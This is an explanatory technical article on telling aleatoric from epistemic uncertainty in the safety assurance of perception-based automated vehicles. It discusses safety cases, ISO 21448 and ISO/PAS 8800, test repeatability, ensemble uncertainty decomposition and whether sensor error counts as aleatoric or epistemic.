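# Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty in the safety assurance of perception-based autonomy

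## What must be shown before a perception system is accepted as safe?

Engineers divide uncertainty about a system into two kinds. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from variation they treat as chance, and more data of the same kind does not reduce it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, which more data or a better model could reduce. Both matter for safety assurance, the work of justifying confidence that a system is safe. In perception-based autonomy, the system is a vehicle or robot that steers by a learned interpretation of its sensor data. Examples include drones, underwater vehicles and service robots, but most of the evidence comes from automated driving.

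A developer who wants to put such a vehicle on the road has to persuade an assessor, a regulator or its own management that the risk is acceptable. Engineers check a conventional brake controller against a written specification. Nobody has a complete specification for recognising a pedestrian, so developers rely heavily on tests, which they run in surroundings that never recur exactly and with sensors that make errors.

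### From the scene to the brakes

A pedestrian in a dark coat steps off the kerb at dusk, some way ahead of an automated car. Troubitsyna, Alvarez and colleagues describe the car's response as a pattern of sensing, understanding, deciding and acting in *Methods and Tools for the Engineering and Assurance of Safe Autonomous Systems*, the record of a 2024 seminar of safety and machine-learning specialists. A camera and a lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses) gather data, perception software builds a model of the surroundings, and decision software plans a manoeuvre from that model.

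*Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025) breaks the camera's part of this chain into finer steps, in a worked example for the British standards body BSI. The example is a traffic sign detector, but the steps also apply to detecting pedestrians. Software first cleans up each image and may reject one that is too dark or too noisy. A neural network, a program whose behaviour comes from numbers fitted to example data, then draws a labelled box around each object. An object database combines these results with data from other channels and estimates where each object is and where it is heading. The decision software works only from this database, so even a faultless braking algorithm will do the wrong thing if the pedestrian's entry is missing, late or two metres out of place.

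Chance affects a test from the start, because the tester does not choose the cloud cover, the pedestrian's coat or the moment the pedestrian steps out. This variation is domain randomness. The camera adds more randomness, because few photons reach each pixel at dusk and their number varies from frame to frame. But a camera mounted slightly askew also adds the same error to every frame, and the engineers do not know about this error until somebody measures it.

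The uncertainty in the network is mostly epistemic. Its parameters are fixed once training ends, but nobody can predict how it will interpret an image unlike those it was trained on. Burton and Herd (2023), in *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning*, distinguish poor generalisation to events the network has not encountered from poor robustness, where similar inputs lead to different behaviour. They also caution that the probability a network assigns to its answer may not match the actual probability that the answer is right. Aleatoric uncertainty matters again at the end of the chain, where tyre grip on a wet road varies by chance.

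Burton and Herd classify these uncertainties by whether they arise in the environment, the observations or the technical system. These categories do not correspond neatly to the distinction between chance and ignorance. For example, the light level on a given evening is a matter of chance to the tester, but not knowing which light levels make the detector fail is ignorance that an engineer could remedy with enough work.

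### The safety case and its two reference points

The developer presents a safety case, also called an assurance argument, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Its main claim might be that the detector locates hazardous objects to within 20 centimetres often enough. Narrower claims support the main one, and each rests on evidence or an explicit assumption. In the structure that Burton and Herd describe, the developer must argue, among other things, that the safety requirements are complete, that the training and test data represent the conditions of use, and that people labelled the images accurately. Any of these claims can be wrong even when the test results are faultless.

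Engineers describe the stated use as an operational design domain (ODD), the set of conditions for which they designed the system. An ODD might include urban roads in daylight and dusk, up to a certain speed, and exclude snow. Hawkins recommends building the ODD incrementally, as the developer learns which features of the surroundings affect the detector. Troubitsyna and colleagues report that seminar participants called the poor specification and inconsistency of ODDs across the industry a critical issue.

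An ODD lists conditions but not how often each one occurs. The operational profile is the probability distribution of the situations a system meets in service. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a detector misses 1 pedestrian in 1,000 by day and 20 in 1,000 at dusk. If 5% of the pedestrians in the test data appear at dusk, the measured miss rate is about 2 in 1,000. A fleet that works evenings and meets 40% of its pedestrians at dusk will miss between 8 and 9 in 1,000, even though the software and the ODD are the same.

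Burton and Herd put the target into symbols. Let i be an input, M(i) the model's output for it, A the assumptions about the ODD and the rest of the vehicle, and G the guarantee that the output must satisfy. The ideal would be that G holds for every input that meets A. Since some errors always remain in a realistic model, they settle for a probability:

P( G(i, M(i)) holds | A(i) holds ) ≥ AC

Here i follows the operational profile, and AC is the acceptance criterion, the success rate the developer has committed to reach. The tester cannot compute the left-hand side, because nobody knows the profile of an open road exactly. Instead, the tester computes the share of failures λ in a finite set of samples, usually weighted equally, and checks whether 1 − λ reaches AC. Burton and Herd call the possible difference between λ and the true failure rate in operation the assurance gap. Closing this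 gap requires statistics for the sampling error and judgement for everything else, above all for the assumption that the samples resemble the conditions the system will meet in operation.

### Why so much rests on statistical tests

Older safety engineering required proof or exhaustive checks, so accepting a perception system on the basis of a percentage needs justification. Burton and Herd trace the difficulty to what they call the semantic gap, the difference between what people intend a system to do and what they manage to write down. People know what a pedestrian is, but no one can define one as a rule over pixel values, which are all the network receives. In practice, the labelled training images stand in for the missing specification, with whatever omissions and mistakes they contain.

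Without a written rule, there is little to prove formally. Participants in the 2024 seminar thought it unlikely that formal modelling of neural networks would become feasible, though they reported successes with path planning and saw a use for proofs about the monitors placed around a network. The difficulty grows with the complexity of the task and is not inherent to machine learning. Detecting pedestrians in a city street is much more complex than an earlier case described by Burton and Herd, in which the function and learning method were simple enough for the developers to determine the relevant properties with high certainty and build a convincing argument.

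So the requirement on the detector becomes a rate, and Hawkins shows how an engineer might derive one. His example starts with a permissible number of missed stop signs per 1,000 miles for the whole vehicle. Dividing by the number of signs the car should meet over that distance gives an allowed probability of missing any one sign. Each sign appears in many frames, so the system architect decides how many detections the decision software needs, and uses speed and worst-case braking to work out how early it needs them. The resulting requirement is that the detector find and correctly locate stop signs on the vehicle's path in 95% of the frames in which one is within 80 metres. Further requirements limit position errors to 1.2 metres and false detections to about 1% of frames, since needless braking can cause rear-end collisions.

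A per-frame detection rate does not show whether a detector misses some signs entirely. At roughly 20 metres a second and 30 frames a second, a sign stays in range for about 120 frames, and the requirement allows six misses. Scattered misses would do no harm. But a detector also scores 95% if it finds nineteen signs in every frame and never finds a twentieth that is half hidden by a branch. Bad light also lasts from one frame to the next, so for the pedestrian at dusk the clustering of the misses matters at least as much as their number.

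This is one reason the seminar participants regarded a "safety metric" for a learned component as a contradiction in terms. Safety is a property of the whole vehicle in its surroundings, so someone has to argue from the component's performance to the vehicle's safety. The participants knew of no agreed method for doing so.

Some doubts about a measured rate cannot be expressed as a number. Burton and Herd use a four-level scale of uncertainty from the economist Sheila Dow. Variance and confidence intervals describe the first two levels adequately. The third level concerns whether the evidence is complete. The fourth concerns whether the analyst understands the structure of the problem, and it can only be judged qualitatively. A detector's measured rate can therefore have a very narrow confidence interval while its safety case remains poor because of uncertainty at the third or fourth level.

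### Hazards without a broken part

ISO 26262, the car industry's long-standing standard for faults, covers software bugs and hardware failures. But a car may also fail to brake because its perception network misses a pedestrian, even when the camera and network both work as intended.

*Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (ISO 21448, 2022) covers this case. It addresses the absence of unreasonable risk from functional insufficiencies. The specification may be inadequate, for instance because nobody considered pedestrians who push bicycles, or the implementation may perform inadequately, as when the detector has too little contrast to work with at dusk. The standard also covers foreseeable misuse, but not cyberattacks, deliberate abuse or the faults that ISO 26262 covers.

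An insufficiency can exist for years without causing a hazard until the vehicle meets a triggering condition, a circumstance in the surroundings that exposes the weakness. *Evolving Landscapes of Collaborative Testing for ADAS & AD*, from the automotive testing standards association ASAM, describes triggering conditions as specific conditions of a driving scenario that initiate a reaction of the system and possibly a hazardous event. In the running example, the hazard arises only when the detector's need for contrast (the insufficiency) is combined with a dark coat against a dark hedge (the triggering condition).

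Developers who follow ISO 21448 identify hazards, set acceptance criteria for the remaining risk, and search for insufficiencies and the conditions that trigger them. They can then modify the system, restrict its function (for example, by excluding unlit roads after sunset) or hand control to a human. Through testing, they must show that the vehicle behaves safely in known scenarios and that hazardous scenarios nobody has thought of are rare enough. The second task is much harder because engineers can stage only known scenarios on a test track. For unknown ones, they have to sample real-world conditions and count the unforeseen hazardous scenarios they encounter, so the strength of the evidence depends on the quality of the sample.

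Burton and Herd note that safety problems with driving assistance systems originally motivated ISO 21448. The seminar participants called the standard "notoriously ambiguous" for assessing the safety of machine learning. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), or ISO/PAS 8800, fills some of the gaps. (A PAS, or publicly available specification, is an ISO document short of a full International Standard.) ISO/PAS 8800 extends ISO 26262 to cover malfunctions of AI elements and ISO 21448 to cover their insufficiencies. The additions include a causal model of AI errors, a safety lifecycle, a method for deriving safety requirements for the AI system, and guidance on managing data, testing, and monitoring after release. Datasets have their own lifecycle, with requirements, verification and maintenance, which makes sense if the data serve as a specification.

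The ISO document sets no pass mark. ISO explains in the introduction that applications vary too widely and the technology changes too fast for detailed requirements that would guarantee an acceptably low risk. The document focuses instead on how to build an argument for the particular project, so acceptance depends on the safety case and its supporting evidence.

ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800 are both in force and under revision. The 2022 edition of ISO 21448 is still the published one, but ISO opened the working-draft stage of its successor on 3 July 2026. ISO marked ISO/PAS 8800 for revision on 10 February 2026 and has abandoned two projects to revise it as a two-part specification. On 7 October 2026 it registered two projects for full International Standards, *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1*, on definitions and concepts, and *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 2*, on general requirements.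 Their numbers, 8800-1 and 8800-2, suggest that they will succeed ISO/PAS 8800, though ISO does not commit to that in the project records. Since June 2026, ISO has also been preparing a companion report on applying ISO/PAS 8800 to automotive use cases.

### The claim about physical tests

If acceptance under the standards depends mainly on evidence, the quality of physical tests matters. In *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy*, a paper for the 2026 Safety-Critical Systems Symposium, Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti (2025) examine why the assurance of AI-based systems falls short of that for conventional ones. They claim that physical testing lacks controllability, observability and repeatability. They attribute the lack of repeatability to aleatoric uncertainty, which they identify with domain randomness, and to epistemic uncertainty, which they identify with sensor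 errors.

Controllability is the tester's ability to set up the starting conditions and supply the intended inputs. Observability is the ability to see enough of what happened to judge whether it was correct. Carnegie Mellon University's *Testing in a Non-Deterministic World* (2016) treats both as prerequisites of any test, together with an oracle, a source for the expected behaviour. Repeatability is the degree to which a test gives the same result when it is run again under the same stated conditions. *Rethink Repeatable Measures of Robot Performance with Statistical Query* (Weng, Capito and colleagues, 2025) lists it among the main expectations for a standardised robot test, along with accuracy and efficiency.

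Controllability is limited in track tests because a tester can pull a dummy pedestrian across the track on a timed rail but cannot reproduce the same sky conditions. Observability is also limited. If the car stops, the tester may not know whether it recognised the dummy or braked for a shadow, and the tester needs a better instrument than the lidar to establish that the lidar misjudged the distance. Both limits make tests harder to repeat. When one run ends in a stop and the next in a collision with the dummy, the conditions may have changed in a way that nobody recorded.

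Saying that physical tests "lack" these properties is too strong if it means they have none of them. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) ranks simulation highest for controllability, followed by closed courses and then public roads. Closed courses rank above public roads because testers can script the other road users. The claim is more accurate for a drive through city traffic than for a rehearsed manoeuvre on a proving ground.

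The second half of the claim is more open to dispute. Photon noise in a camera seems aleatoric and a crooked mounting seems epistemic, yet both are sensor errors, so classing all sensor error as epistemic needs justification. The claim also leaves open how much of the scatter between runs comes from the surroundings, the sensors and the vehicle's own software, and whether a simulator that removes the scatter still tests the same thing. It is also not obvious that a safety case needs repeatable tests. An engineer confirming a repair does need them, but one estimating the failure rate at dusk needs the dusk to vary as it does in service. If the car fails to detect the dummy in one run out of fifty, that fraction is a rough first estimate of the failure rate the safety case has to state.

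## How are aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty told apart?

When a car misses a dummy pedestrian in one run out of fifty, the tester may attribute the miss to chance or to an undiscovered difference between the runs. Engineers usually call the uncertainty epistemic if more information would have removed it, and aleatoric if not. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019) build their widely used survey, *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, around this test. Their standard example of aleatoric uncertainty is a coin toss, and their epistemic example is the Swahili word *kichwa*, which might mean "head" or "tail". Someone who knows no Swahili could give each meaning a probability of one half, as with the coin, but could remove the uncertainty by checking a dictionary.

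### Reducible by whom, with what data and which model?

The same uncertainty can be aleatoric under one definition and epistemic under another. Suppose someone tosses a coin and covers it with a hand. Before the toss, most people would call the uncertainty aleatoric. After the toss, the outcome is fixed, but a bystander still gives heads a probability of one half. The bystander could learn from a thousand more tosses whether the coin is fair, but not which side of the covered coin is up. If "irreducible" means that more data of the same kind does not help, the uncertainty is still aleatoric. But it is also epistemic, because the bystander lacks knowledge that anyone could get by lifting the hand.

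Suppose a child may be standing behind a parked van, out of the camera's view. More training images of vans improve the estimate of how often someone stands behind one, say one van in 200, but they don't show whether anyone is behind this van. A data scientist who takes the camera image as given will therefore call the uncertainty aleatoric. The engineer who designs the car's behaviour can call it epistemic, because the car can slow down, move towards the middle of the road and see past the van's bumper a second later. A roadside camera on the far side would also show whether anyone is there. Even with the same image, a better model might reduce the uncertainty if its developers had trained it to detect feet visible under the van.

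Whether an uncertainty counts as aleatoric or epistemic can also depend on timing. The structural engineers Armen Der Kiureghian and Ove Ditlevsen discussed such cases in 2009, in *Aleatory or epistemic? Does it matter?* Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci, in *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy*, recount their argument that an uncertainty may count as epistemic until whoever is gathering information decides to stop, and as aleatoric from then on. For the car, that moment comes when it is so close to the van that it must either brake or drive past.

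Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, describes a case in which the source of the data determines whether they reduce uncertainty. Inputs fall into two regions. All the training data come from region 0, where the labels are fair coin flips, while a hidden bit fixes every label in region 1. However many training examples there are, they carry no information about the hidden bit, so a user who wants to know a label in region 1 still has one bit of uncertainty. A single example from region 1 would remove all of it. In driving, region 0 might be daytime traffic, and the hidden bit might be whether a new type of reflective jacket confuses the detector at night.

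Young concludes that whether an uncertainty is reducible depends on how data are collected. On this view, epistemic uncertainty has one part that more of the same data would remove and another that only data from elsewhere would remove. Young's construction is an extreme case, since the training data include nothing from region 1, but Young also analyzes a milder one in which a small share η of the samples comes from there. The uncertainty then shrinks, but the number of samples needed grows as 1/η. If one frame in 100,000 shows the jacket at night, an engineer who collects frames indiscriminately needs something like 100,000 of them before the uncertainty falls much, while a few staged night runs would reduce it as much.

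Some statisticians see no need to distinguish two kinds of uncertainty. *It's all in your head* (2026) sets out this subjectivist view, which draws on the work of Bruno de Finetti and holds that a probability always expresses somebody's rational degree of belief, whatever caused the uncertainty. The covered coin and the next toss both get a probability of one half, and the calculation is the same whether the uncertainty is called aleatoric or epistemic. Hüllermeier and Waegeman accept that the source of the uncertainty may be irrelevant to someone who has to decide at once. But they reply that a decision-maker can often refuse to decide, wait, or gather information first, as in slowing down before the van, and then it matters whether the information exists.

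### How the choice of model moves the boundary

Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen wrote that the two concepts make unambiguous sense only "within the confines of a model of analysis" (quoted in Hüllermeier and Waegeman), so the same uncertainty may be aleatoric in one model and epistemic in another. In Kirchhof and colleagues' summary of the paper, modellers choose the label themselves and use it to tell others which uncertainties they intend to reduce.

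Whether uncertainty is aleatoric or epistemic can depend on the model used to describe it. Suppose an engineer runs braking tests on a wet road and records only the car's speed. The stopping distance varies from run to run, and the engineer describes the scatter with a probability distribution, so in that model the scatter is aleatoric. A colleague who also measures the depth of the water on the same road can explain part of the scatter. The remaining uncertainty about that part is epistemic, because it concerns how stopping distance depends on depth, which further runs would reveal.

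*System Theoretic View on Uncertainties*, by the Bosch engineers Gansch and Adee, gives the example of a universe that contains only two planets. One astronomer uses Newton's laws to predict every future position from the starting conditions, and so has no uncertainty about where a planet will be. Another records positions for a long time and maps how often each planet is in each place. On that map, the uncertainty about a planet's position at a given moment is aleatoric. Both descriptions are correct and useful. Gansch and Adee accept that quantum processes are inherently random, but they hold that for larger objects the modeller chooses between a deterministic and a probabilistic description. In traffic, then, "inherent randomness" is nearly always relative to what the engineers have chosen to measure.

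In a diagram by Hüllermeier and Waegeman, two classes overlap along a single feature, meaning one measured property of each input, and separate completely when a second feature is added. A detector that had to tell pedestrians from litter bins by brightness alone would face such an overlap at dusk. More brightness readings would not resolve it, but an infrared camera might. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating estimates of both kinds of uncertainty, likewise describes measuring additional features as a way to reduce aleatoric uncertainty by reformulating the problem.

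Adding the extra feature increases epistemic uncertainty because the same data has to cover more combinations of values. With 10,000 labelled examples spread evenly over ten levels of brightness, the developer has 1,000 examples for each level. Adding ten levels of temperature creates 100 combinations, with only 100 examples for each. Every developer who adds a sensor faces this trade-off, and a safety case that counts the removed overlap as a gain also has to account for the thinner data.

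"Model" can also mean the family of functions from which training picks one. Hüllermeier and Waegeman compare the best conceivable predictor for the given inputs, the best predictor within the chosen family, and the predictor that training actually produced. The uncertainty that remains even for the best conceivable predictor is aleatoric. Model uncertainty arises if the family does not contain that predictor, and approximation uncertainty arises if training has not found the best member of the family. They count both as epistemic, but more data reduces only approximation uncertainty. They consider the family so flexible for large neural networks that model uncertainty nearly disappears, while approximation uncertainty tends to be high, especially where data are sparse.

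Researchers disagree about whether model uncertainty is aleatoric or epistemic. Kirchhof and colleagues give the example of a linear model fitted to a curved relationship. More data cannot remove the error caused by the missing curvature. Some researchers define aleatoric uncertainty as the error that the best model in the family still makes with infinite data, so they must call this error aleatoric. Hüllermeier and Waegeman call it epistemic because a developer can reduce it by switching to a more flexible family.

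Differences in vocabulary make the distinction harder to draw. *Machine Learning* (2025), a review that compares usage in physics and machine learning, notes that the two fields differ over what a "model" is and what is uncertain about it. It also quotes "statistical" and "systematic" as other names for aleatoric and epistemic, which may tempt engineers to sort sensor errors by name alone.

### Splitting a network's uncertainty into two numbers

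A single probability does not show which kind of uncertainty it reflects. Hüllermeier and Waegeman compare a coin known to be fair with a coin whose bias is completely unknown. The probability of heads is one half for both, because the unknown coin's probability is an average over all its possible biases. To distinguish the two coins, an analyst has to record how much the plausible models' predictions differ, as well as their average.

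Developers of neural networks often approximate the set of plausible models with an ensemble, several copies of a network trained from different random starting values. For a given image, network θ outputs a probability p(θ) that the image contains a pedestrian. The uncertainty of a yes-or-no answer with probability p is its entropy, measured in bits:

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

Entropy is 1 bit at p = 0.5, and it falls to 0 as p approaches 0 or 1. If p̄ is the average of the networks' probabilities, then

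H(p̄) = mean of H(p(θ)) + I

The left-hand side is the total uncertainty. Researchers usually treat the mean entropy of the individual networks as aleatoric uncertainty and I, the mutual information between the answer and the choice of network, as epistemic uncertainty. Mutual information is the average number of bits someone would learn about the answer by finding out which network is right. It measures the networks' disagreement and is zero when they all give the same probability.

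Suppose that four networks give probabilities of 0.99, 0.99, 0.01 and 0.01 for "pedestrian". Their average is 0.5, so the total uncertainty is 1 bit. But each network is nearly certain, with an entropy of only 0.08 bits, and the remaining 0.92 bits come from disagreement between the networks. If all four give 0.5, the total is again 1 bit, but none of it comes from disagreement. A developer who looks only at the average cannot tell these cases apart.

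| Probabilities from the four networks | Total (bits) | Mean entropy | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99, 0.99, 0.01, 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.92 |
| 0.9, 0.7, 0.3, 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 0.01, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0 |

For a continuous quantity y, such as the distance to the pedestrian, variance takes the place of entropy:

Var(y) = mean over θ of Var(y | θ) + variance over θ of E(y | θ)

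Here E(y | θ) is the mean distance that network θ predicts. If four networks estimate 30, 30, 34 and 34 metres, each with a standard deviation of 1 metre, the mean variance is 1 square metre, the variance between their estimates is 4, and the total variance is 5.

*Estimating Risk and Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) proves another formula for splitting the total variance, for networks that each return a list of values representing the possible outcomes. The epistemic part is the variance between networks at each position in the list, averaged over the positions, and the aleatoric part is the variance along the averaged list. The two formulas agree for the four distances above. If one network in each pair reports a standard deviation of 3 metres instead of 1, the total rises to 9 square metres, of which the first formula counts 5 as aleatoric and 4 as epistemic. For bell-shaped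 estimates listed in ascending order, the 2019 formula counts 4 as aleatoric and 5 as epistemic. The extra square metre comes from the networks' disagreement about how noisy the measurement is. This is ignorance about chance, so mathematically it can be counted as either kind of uncertainty.

### Things the model has no category for

All four networks in the example estimate whether a pedestrian is there. None of these formulas measures the risk that this is the wrong question. Gansch and Adee therefore add a third kind, ontological uncertainty, defined as "complete ignorance in the model of a relevant aspect of the system". In their two-planet universe, it is the possibility of a third planet. If its pull disturbs the orbits, Newton's equations for two bodies and the map of past positions are both wrong, and more precise measurements of the two known planets will not correct either.

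Gansch and Adee give a driving example in which the developers of a camera classifier expect only cars and pedestrians. They assign illustrative probabilities to what the camera will meet: 0.6 for a car, 0.3 for a pedestrian and 0.1 for something unknown. These frequencies express aleatoric uncertainty. When the object is a car, the classifier reports "car" with probability 0.9, "pedestrian" with 0.005 and nothing with 0.045. Gansch and Adee leave the remaining 0.05 undivided between "car" and "pedestrian" to represent epistemic uncertainty, because the analysts do not know the classifier's performance exactly. When the object is unknown, the classifier reports nothing with probability 0.7. On these figures, unknown objects make up a tenth of the encounters but nearly two thirds of the cases in which the classifier reports nothing.

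The argument for naming ontological uncertainty separately is that its remedies differ from those for epistemic uncertainty. More observation and refinement of the existing model will reduce epistemic uncertainty, whereas ontological uncertainty requires a broader study of the domain and new categories. Gansch and Adee also recommend restricting the ODD and monitoring the fleet after release. They think uncertainty tolerance, such as redundancy or built-in uncertainty estimates, can hardly cope with ontological uncertainty, because designers can build in only what they know. As a rule of thumb, they associate epistemic uncertainty with a model's accuracy and ontological uncertainty with its correctness, but they concede that the boundary is blurred.

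*The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) describes the same problem as uncertainty about whether the frame itself (the variables, categories and class of models) is adequate. It lists other fields' names for this, including "deep uncertainty" in policy analysis and "Knightian uncertainty" in economics. In *Position: Predictive Uncertainty Is Not Enough*, Aldoma, Gurbindo and Brando also argue for a third component in safety-critical uses, which they call uncertainty about the domain.

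Ontological uncertainty is arguably part of epistemic uncertainty, since it too comes from not knowing something. Hüllermeier and Waegeman warn that uncertainty becomes difficult, if not impossible, to assess when new classes can appear. For example, nobody can estimate Gansch and Adee's figure of 0.1 from data that annotators have sorted only into cars and pedestrians. Someone has to search the recordings for things that are neither, and even then the estimate covers only the kinds of surprise that a person would notice.

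### Do the two numbers measure what their names suggest?

Criticism of the two-way split has recently grown sharper. In *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, Bickford Smith, Kossen and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers use the two terms for too many quantities. "Aleatoric" has meant the scatter in the training data, the scatter in the evaluation data, the mean entropy of the current networks, and the entropy that would remain after infinite data. "Epistemic" has meant uncertainty about a network's parameters, the mutual information, and the reduction in entropy that infinite data would bring. These quantities coincide only in special cases.

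The 0.92 bits of disagreement correctly forecast how much uncertainty more data will remove only if one of the four networks is right. If the image is a dark smear for which even a perfect model would give 0.5, the full 1 bit of uncertainty will remain even with unlimited data. Bickford Smith and colleagues tested such forecasts in simple simulations where they could calculate everything exactly. With little training data, the mutual information was often far from the reduction that unlimited data eventually brought, and the error went away as the data grew. They still found mutual information useful for choosing which examples to label next, probably because it tracks how much the next few examples will reduce uncertainty about the parameters.

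One proposal starts from the decision to be made. The user states the loss from each possible mistake, and the uncertainty is the expected loss of the action that looks best on current beliefs. This gives variance if the loss is squared error, and entropy if it is a logarithmic penalty. The reducible part is the current uncertainty minus the uncertainty expected after unlimited further data. Calculating it requires specifying the loss, the learning method and the policy for collecting data, so it is a formal requirement to state who could reduce the uncertainty, with what data and with which model.

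The choice of loss can completely change how much of the uncertainty counts as reducible. Suppose that missing a pedestrian has a loss of 1,000 and braking needlessly has a loss of 1. At the average probability of 0.5, the car should brake, with an expected loss of 0.5. If the networks that give 0.99 are right, it should still brake, with an expected loss of 0.01. It should also brake if the networks that give 0.01 are right, because the expected loss is 0.99 for braking and 10 for driving on. The average of 0.01 and 0.99 is 0.5, so finding out which networks are right doesn't reduce the expected loss. None of the uncertainty is therefore reducible when measured by the braking decision, although 92% of it is when measured by entropy.

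Researchers also disagree about what epistemic uncertainty should measure. Kirchhof and colleagues consider a learner that has ruled out every model except two, one certain that the answer is yes and one certain that it is no. Measured by mutual information, epistemic uncertainty is then at its maximum. Under axioms proposed by Lisa Wimmer and colleagues, it is close to zero, because it shrinks as the set of plausible models shrinks. The ensemble with outputs of 0.99 and 0.01 is almost the same case. Other methods measure how far the input lies from the training data, so their result here depends on the input.

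Experiments with real estimators have not kept the two parts separate either. Kirchhof and colleagues report that Mucsányi and co-workers tested twelve methods and found rank correlations of 0.8 to 0.999 between the aleatoric and epistemic estimates. The aleatoric estimates detected unfamiliar inputs about as well as the epistemic ones did. The concepts could still differ, because a dark, blurred image is often both ambiguous and rare in the training data, and approximation errors could also explain the correlation. Kirchhof and colleagues answer that Gruber's group found that the total uncertainty does not split into a sum even in the prediction interval of a linear model. In *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (2023), Gruber and her co-authors attribute part of the dispute to the old disagreement between frequentist and Bayesian statisticians, since what counts as reducible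 depends on what counts as knowledge.

Young gives a reason to distrust disagreement between networks as a measure of epistemic uncertainty. He trained ensembles of eight small networks on a noisy version of the two-region problem, in which the true epistemic uncertainty stays at 0.53 bits however long training lasts. The ensemble's estimate fell from about 0.33 bits early in training to about 0.0005 bits at the end, because training had driven all eight networks to the same hedged answer. This collapse occurs when the training objective has one best solution. An ensemble trained once on a fixed dataset is closer to another case in Young's analysis, that of linear models with more parameters than training examples. In those models, disagreement away from the training data depends on the size of the random starting values, which the developer sets. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in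 *Position: Epistemic uncertainty estimation methods are fundamentally incomplete*, object more broadly to the common methods that place a probability distribution over the probabilities.

The last row of the table is the worst case for safety. All four networks give a pedestrian a probability of 0.01, so the total uncertainty is only 0.08 bits. If 99% of such images do contain a pedestrian, the networks are almost always wrong, and neither the aleatoric nor the epistemic component reveals it. *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (Alamri, Caprio and Brown, 2026) adds a third term for this error, a bias that compares the average prediction with the truth. All three terms are derived from a loss that is lowest on average when the predicted probabilities match the true ones. For the four mistaken networks, the bias is about 6.5 bits. The developer cannot calculate it from the networks alone, because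 it depends on the true probabilities, and so has to test the networks against labelled data.

Alamri and colleagues say their result explains why the published measures differ, since each follows from a different choice of loss. They also report that Sale and co-authors (2026) defend the dichotomy more directly, holding that it is sound and that its problems come from the present mathematical frameworks. Young anticipates another defence, that "reducible" only meant reducible in principle, by some kind of data. He replies that many developers act on the stricter meaning, for example when they respond to high epistemic uncertainty by collecting more data from the same source. Even Kirchhof and colleagues would keep both words as rough labels, provided that authors define exactly what they mean. The criticisms undermine the numerical estimates far more than the idea that chance and ignorance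 call for different action.

### What a safety engineer can keep

Even with a fixed model and a fixed way of collecting data, the distinction still matters for how failures will occur. Suppose an engineer expects a detector to miss 1 pedestrian in 1,000. The uncertainty could be pure chance, with each pedestrian facing an independent risk of 1 in 1,000. It could also come from a possible flaw, if the engineer is 99% confident that the detector misses nobody but allows a 1% probability that it misses one pedestrian in ten. Over 1,000 pedestrians, pure chance gives a 37% probability of no misses, and more than a handful would be unusual. The possible flaw gives a 99% probability of no misses and a 1% probability of about 100. An assessor who sees only the expected rate cannot distinguish a steady, low rate of accidents from a small chance of disaster across the whole fleet.

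In the pure-chance case, where the miss rate is already known to be 1 in 1,000, the engineer learns nothing new from fifty detections in a row. In the flaw case, the same detections cut the probability of the flaw from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 19,000, provided that the tests would expose it. If the flaw appears only at dusk and all the tests take place at noon, its probability stays at 1 in 100. This is Young's two-region problem again, so a plan to "collect more data" should specify the conditions under which the data will be collected.

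The labels are most useful when the safety case records what they are relative to. If an uncertainty is labelled only "aleatoric", readers may conclude that nothing can be done about it. With the label "aleatoric given the camera image", a reviewer has reason to ask whether a lidar or a lower speed past parked vans would help. A developer who writes "epistemic, reducible by staged night runs" is committed to a test. If the list of object types may be incomplete, people need to search for what is missing, because neither more runs nor lower disagreement between networks will show that the list is complete.

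The tester with one miss in fifty runs can use the labels in the same way. If the log contains only the car's speed and the dummy's position, the miss is aleatoric relative to that log. If the tester adds the sun's height and finds that the miss happened in the only run with the sun directly behind the dummy, the sun's position may explain the miss. A dozen more runs with the sun in that position will show whether the detector always fails there or only sometimes.

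## Is sensor error aleatoric or epistemic?

Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti treat sensor errors as epistemic uncertainty when they explain why physical tests are hard to repeat, but most researchers who build perception networks class sensor noise as aleatoric. Suppose a lidar measures the distance to a dummy pedestrian as 30.3 metres, and a survey shows that it is really 30.0 metres. Calling the 30-centimetre error epistemic suggests that somebody should find its cause, while calling it aleatoric suggests that the car should allow for it.

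*What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?* (Kendall and Gal, 2017) gives the usual machine-learning reason for classing sensor error as aleatoric. It describes aleatoric uncertainty as noise inherent in the observations, such as sensor noise, which would remain no matter how much more data was collected. For example, training a network on a million dark images instead of a thousand does not reduce the grain in the next dark image it receives.

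Later work has widened the aleatoric category. In *A Review and Comparative Study on Probabilistic Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, Feng, Harakeh and colleagues (2020) include the sensor's limits. They expect high aleatoric uncertainty for distant objects that return only a few lidar points and for objects in colour camera images taken at night. *UECP* (2026), which covers vehicles that share perception data, adds measurement errors in general, and *Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Navigation* (2026) adds blur and occlusion. *Uncertainty in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Khan, Beena and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 186 studies of software-controlled machines, also treats sensor noise as aleatoric.

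The argument for calling sensor error epistemic is that the dummy's distance is fixed, not random, and whoever reads the lidar doesn't know it exactly. The *Guide to the expression of uncertainty in measurement* (GUM), which Czarnecki and Salay (2018) cite in *Towards a Framework to Manage Perceptual Uncertainty for Safe Automated Driving*, similarly defines uncertainty as the spread of values that someone could reasonably attribute to the measured quantity. Engineers can also reduce the error by recalibrating the lidar, cleaning it or buying a better one.

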